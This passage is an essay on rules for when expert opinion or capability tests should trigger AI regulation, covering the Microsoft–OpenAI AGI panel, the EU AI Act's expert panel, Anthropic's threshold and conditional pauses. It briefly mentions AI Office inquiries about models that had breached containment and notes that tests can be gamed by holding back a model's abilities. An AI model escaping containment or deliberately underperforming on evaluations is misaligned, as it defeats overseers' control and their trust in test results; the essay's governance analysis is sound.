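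Microsoft and OpenAI once made revenue and research rights depend on an expert panel's judgment. Under the agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced in October 2025, an independent panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had built AGI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until that verification or through 2030, whichever came first. Verification would therefore have benefited OpenAI at Microsoft's expense. In the announcement, OpenAI didn't say who would sit on the panel or how it would vote.

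The arrangement lasted six months. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that the revenue payments would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and did not mention the panel. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, infers that the clause no longer applies. He also describes an earlier version that reportedly defined AGI by the ability to earn about $100 billion in profit. So the companies had tried a sum of money, then a panel of experts, and finally settled on a date, which is a crude guide to AI progress but leaves them no room to dispute whether it has been reached.

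The European Union has the most complete rule. Its AI Act set up a scientific panel of independent experts that can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the law on general-purpose models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Commission appointed 60 members on 1 June 2026. The voting rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), and they get stricter as the consequences grow:

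- Three members can ask the chair to seek a public hearing.
- One third, or 20 of the 60, can authorise a request for information from an AI company.
- A simple majority of all members, or 31 of the 60, can issue an alert.

Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel needs only "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or has the capabilities that bring stricter duties. A majority who each think a serious risk is 20% likely could reasonably issue an alert. Combining a majority vote with a low standard of proof suits a warning, because it lets the panel warn early without letting a few alarmists trigger an alert.

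But the alert doesn't compel anyone to act. The AI Office has two weeks to process it and can close it without taking any measures. The panel has started with its less drastic powers. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (November 2026) describes members contributing questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had breached containment, but doesn't mention an alert.

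Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, has a threshold that is met when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI improves. No outside panel decides whether it has been met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, then announced on 10 November that it had met it. The company based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had published a document stating that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

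Zinner points out that both can be true, since one judgement is about a model and the other about where the research is heading. This is an unusual case of a company acting on a forecast before there was a capability to measure, which is what an opinion rule is for. The weakness is that the company wrote the rule, judged for itself whether it was met and can revise it. Anthropic brought three versions of the policy into force in the ten weeks to 8 July 2026.

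The last rule concerns safety rather than timing. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until the public strongly supports going ahead and a "broad scientific consensus" holds that developers can do so safely and keep control. The statement had 71,390 signatures by July 2026.

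Only the EU's rule fills in all five variables, though its required confidence is a phrase and not a figure:

| Rule | Group | Required share | Required confidence | Event | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Not stated | Not stated | Above 50% | A safety-minded rival succeeds in building AGI | Two years |
| Microsoft–OpenAI panel | Independent experts | Not announced | Not announced | OpenAI has built AGI | Present |
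| EU qualified alert | Up to 60 appointed experts | More than half | "Reason to suspect" | A model is risky or highly capable | Present |
| Anthropic's threshold | The company | Not stated | Not stated | AI doubles the pace of progress | Not stated |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientists | "Broad" consensus | Not stated | Superintelligence can be built safely | None |

### Who has to convince whom

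The statement reverses the burden of proof. Under it, AI development stops until enough experts agree that going ahead is safe, whereas an expert-consensus threshold lets development carry on as usual until enough experts agree that human-level AI is close.

Suppose 100 experts assess a proposed system. Forty call it dangerous, 30 call it safe and 30 don't know. The developers may proceed if stopping them requires a majority for "dangerous", but not if proceeding requires a majority for "safe". The 30 who don't know decide the outcome in both cases, because they count against whichever answer needs a majority.

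For a single decision-maker who uses the cost rule, the burden of proof makes no difference. With C at 1 and L at 9, stopping when the probability of disaster is above 10% is the same as proceeding only when the probability of safety is at least 90%. The burden of proof matters when a group has to agree. If changing the status quo takes two thirds of the experts, and between one third and two thirds of them favor stopping, the status quo remains, whether that is proceeding or stopping.

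Someone choosing between the two rules should therefore ask which mistake would be harder to undo. A needless ban can be lifted later, although that would not recover the medicines and income lost in the meantime. A disaster caused by a system nobody can control may be permanent. That favours putting the burden on developers, at least for the most capable systems. The main difficulty is that experts may never reach a "broad" consensus on anything so speculative, and a temporary ban would then become permanent without anyone having chosen that. A ban that needed renewing every few years would reduce this danger.

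Altman accepts a version of the same principle for OpenAI's products. He wants the company to be cautious when it is unsure how people might use them, "relaxing constraints with more evidence".

### When answers have consequences

An expert who knows that a law depends on a survey may answer in order to get the law or prevent it. For example, a researcher who wants regulation can report a 50% chance of human-level AI within five years while believing the chance is 30%, and one who fears regulation can report 49% while believing it is 60%.

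Let a be the share who honestly agree, u the share of honest noes who switch to yes, and v the share of honest yeses who switch to no. The measured share is

a × (1 − v) + (1 − a) × u

Suppose 40% of respondents actually agree that human-level AI is five years away. If 20% of the others exaggerate and say they agree, and 5% of those who agree play it down and say they don't, the survey will show 38% + 12% = 50% agreement. Using the median doesn't prevent this, because it limits the effect of a few extreme answers but not of many people shifting their answers just across the five-year cutoff.

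Paying for accuracy, the usual remedy in forecasting, is too weak to prevent dishonest answers here. Suppose organisers promise each respondent $100, minus $100 times the squared error of their forecast. Honest forecasts earn the most on average, but someone who believes 30% and writes 50% expects to lose only $4 ($100 × 0.2²), and wouldn't find out for up to five years. That would deter few people who think a law would save lives or ruin their company.

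Other remedies look more promising. Organisers could run the survey for a year or two before any law depends on it. If agreement then jumped as soon as the law passed, without news from the laboratories to explain it, readers would have reason to suspect that respondents were answering tactically. Lawmakers could also attach modest measures to several levels of confidence, rather than one drastic measure to 50%, so that reaching any one level achieves less. Dishonest answers would also partly cancel out if respondents wanted opposite outcomes. The 2023 ESPAI respondents were split almost evenly between favouring slower and faster progress, but the two sides might not lie equally often.

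### Packing the group, or blocking it

Whoever chooses the experts can strongly influence the result, even when acting in good faith. Adding four venues in 2023 made ESPAI a better survey, but if a law depended on the threshold, the list of venues would need to be fixed in advance so that nobody could add a conference whose researchers were likely to give the answer they wanted.

The EU's regulation has rules to protect its panel from outside influence. Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. No member country may have more than three experts on the panel, so no government can fill it with its own. But the Commission appoints the members, can dismiss those who no longer qualify, and decides what to do with their alerts. If it disliked alerts, it could appoint people reluctant to issue them. Drawing names at random from a fixed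 list would be harder to manipulate, but would sacrifice some expertise.

Experts can block a result by not answering. The EU calculates its majority from all panel members, so in an ordinary vote an absent expert has the same effect as one who votes no. But the regulation also requires the panel to adopt rules for a "silence procedure", in which a proposal usually passes unless someone objects, so silence would count as a yes. Survey designers face a similar choice. A boycott by sceptics helps the threshold to pass if only replies are counted, but it can invalidate the result if a minimum response rate is required.

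Companies can also block agreement by keeping their best evidence private, as METR found when Anthropic redacted much of what had informed its assessment. The EU panel's lower voting bar for information requests helps here, because 20 members who suspect that a company is withholding evidence can ask for it without convincing the 11 more they would need for an alert. The AI Office may refuse the request, but it has to give its reasons.

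### Experts on AI are not experts on policy

A computer scientist may know how fast models are improving and have no idea what a moratorium would do to hospitals, exports or relations with China. This is a good reason not to let experts choose the policy, but a much weaker objection to the threshold, because under the cost rule computer scientists only estimate p. Economists and officials estimate C and L, and elected politicians decide how to weigh them. The EU arrangement is similar, since experts raise the alert and the Commission decides on the measures. The *Statement on Superintelligence* also calls separately for public support.

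The separation isn't complete, because a measure may fail even if the forecast is right. Suppose a measure costs C and has a probability e of preventing a total loss G. It is worth taking only when p is above C ÷ (e × G). With the funder's numbers, C is 1 and G is 10, so a programme certain to work is worthwhile when p is above 10%, and one that works half the time when p is above 20%. A programme with a 10% chance of working would only break even, even if human-level AI were certain to arrive. So if a survey found unanimous agreement about the date, a government would still need to know whether its plan would work. That depends partly on technical questions, such as whether a test can detect a deceptive model, and partly on how companies respond to fines.

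Experts should therefore answer only the question about when human-level AI will arrive. If they are also asked whether they "support urgent action", their answers will mix their knowledge of AI with their politics, and nobody can separate the two afterwards.

### Capability triggers

Many proposals don't ask for opinions. In a conditional pause, a developer commits in advance to stop training or releasing a model if it shows a stated capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, before adequate safeguards exist. Evaluation-based pausing extends this to the whole industry. In the version Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses the relevant work and notifies the other developers, who pause similar work too. They all resume only once safety precautions are in place.

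The main advantage of a test is that nobody has to wait for a survey. Survey respondents' political motives also can't affect the result, although those of the people who run the test can. A developer that would have to pause if its model passed has a reason not to try very hard to bring out the model's abilities. The choice of test is just as contentious. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *The Next Web* reported that they suggested measuring this by how well a model predicts text. Within a week, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

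A trigger also needs a link between the test and the thing people are worried about, which expert opinion can help establish. In the early 2010s, the writer Alexander Kruel interviewed AI researchers by email and asked whether any milestone, once reached, would make them expect human-level AI within five years. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested that human-level AI would be getting close once a machine could learn a very wide range of games from raw input and transfer what it had learned between them. In 2015, a DeepMind program learned 49 Atari games from the screen, but it learned each one from scratch, so it met only part of his condition.

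Kruel's question is clever because it commits experts to an answer before they know the result. Anyone could then hold them to their recorded answers, which would make it harder to keep naming some further feat, the habit Aaronson complains of. A modern version might list ten milestones and ask, for each, "If an AI system did this tomorrow, how likely would human-level AI be within five years?" Any milestone that most experts rated at 50% or more would become a trigger.

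Experts can name the wrong milestone. A trigger based on chess would have gone off in 1997, decades too early. Experts would therefore need to update the list, and to do so before anyone reached the milestones on it.

### A combined rule

Expert surveys and capability tests fail for different reasons, so it makes sense to use both. The EU's AI Act already does something similar. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Act's scientific panel can also alert the AI Office to a model it suspects of meeting the conditions for stricter duties. Either can bring a model under those duties, though the panel's alert does so only if the Commission decides that it should.

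For human-level AI, a government could let either signal trigger cheap preparation and require both for anything expensive:

| Measures | What has to happen first |
|---|---|
| Cheap: draft laws, name the officials in charge, fund safety research, train inspectors | At least half the experts give human-level AI a 10% chance or more within five years, **or** an AI system reaches a milestone named in advance |
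| Costly: compulsory licences, limits on training, a temporary halt | At least half the experts give it a 50% chance or more, **and** independent testers confirm the milestone |

A simplified example shows why this works. Suppose human-level AI has a 10% chance of arriving within five years. Each of the two signals has a 60% chance of appearing if it is that close and a 10% chance if it isn't. Assume the signals are otherwise independent.

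| What people observe | Chance of arrival within five years |
|---|---|
| Neither signal | 2% |
| At least one signal | 33% |
| Both signals | 80% |

A measure that takes few resources and requires a probability of only 10% is justified once at least one of the two signals has appeared, but not before. A measure that takes many resources and requires a probability of 50% is justified when both signals have appeared, but not when we know only that at least one has.

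The result depends heavily on the signals being independent. If experts change their minds only because they saw the same test result, the survey adds nothing, and seeing both signals gives 40% instead of 80%. The costly measures would then go ahead on too little evidence. Officials can also use the experts' written reasons to check for this problem. If nearly everyone cites the milestone itself, officials should treat the two signals as one and look for further evidence, such as progress in robotics or an outside assessment of how far AI is speeding up research.

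On some readings, the condition for cheap preparation has already been met. In 2023, the answers of ESPAI respondents who gave years for HLMI narrowly met it. The two feats that Aaronson's colleagues would once have called a reason to panic happened in 2026, but nobody had written them into a rule. The condition for costly preparation is further from being met, since no broad survey has found a majority who put the probability at 50%.

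Costly measures should also expire, say after a year, unless a new survey and a new round of tests support them. Some alarms will be false however well calibrated the experts are, and a government that can't end a false alarm will be slow to respond to the next one. The cheap measures can stay in place. Laws drafted and inspectors trained ten years before they are needed will require some updating, but they will still be more useful than a plan started after the experts agree.
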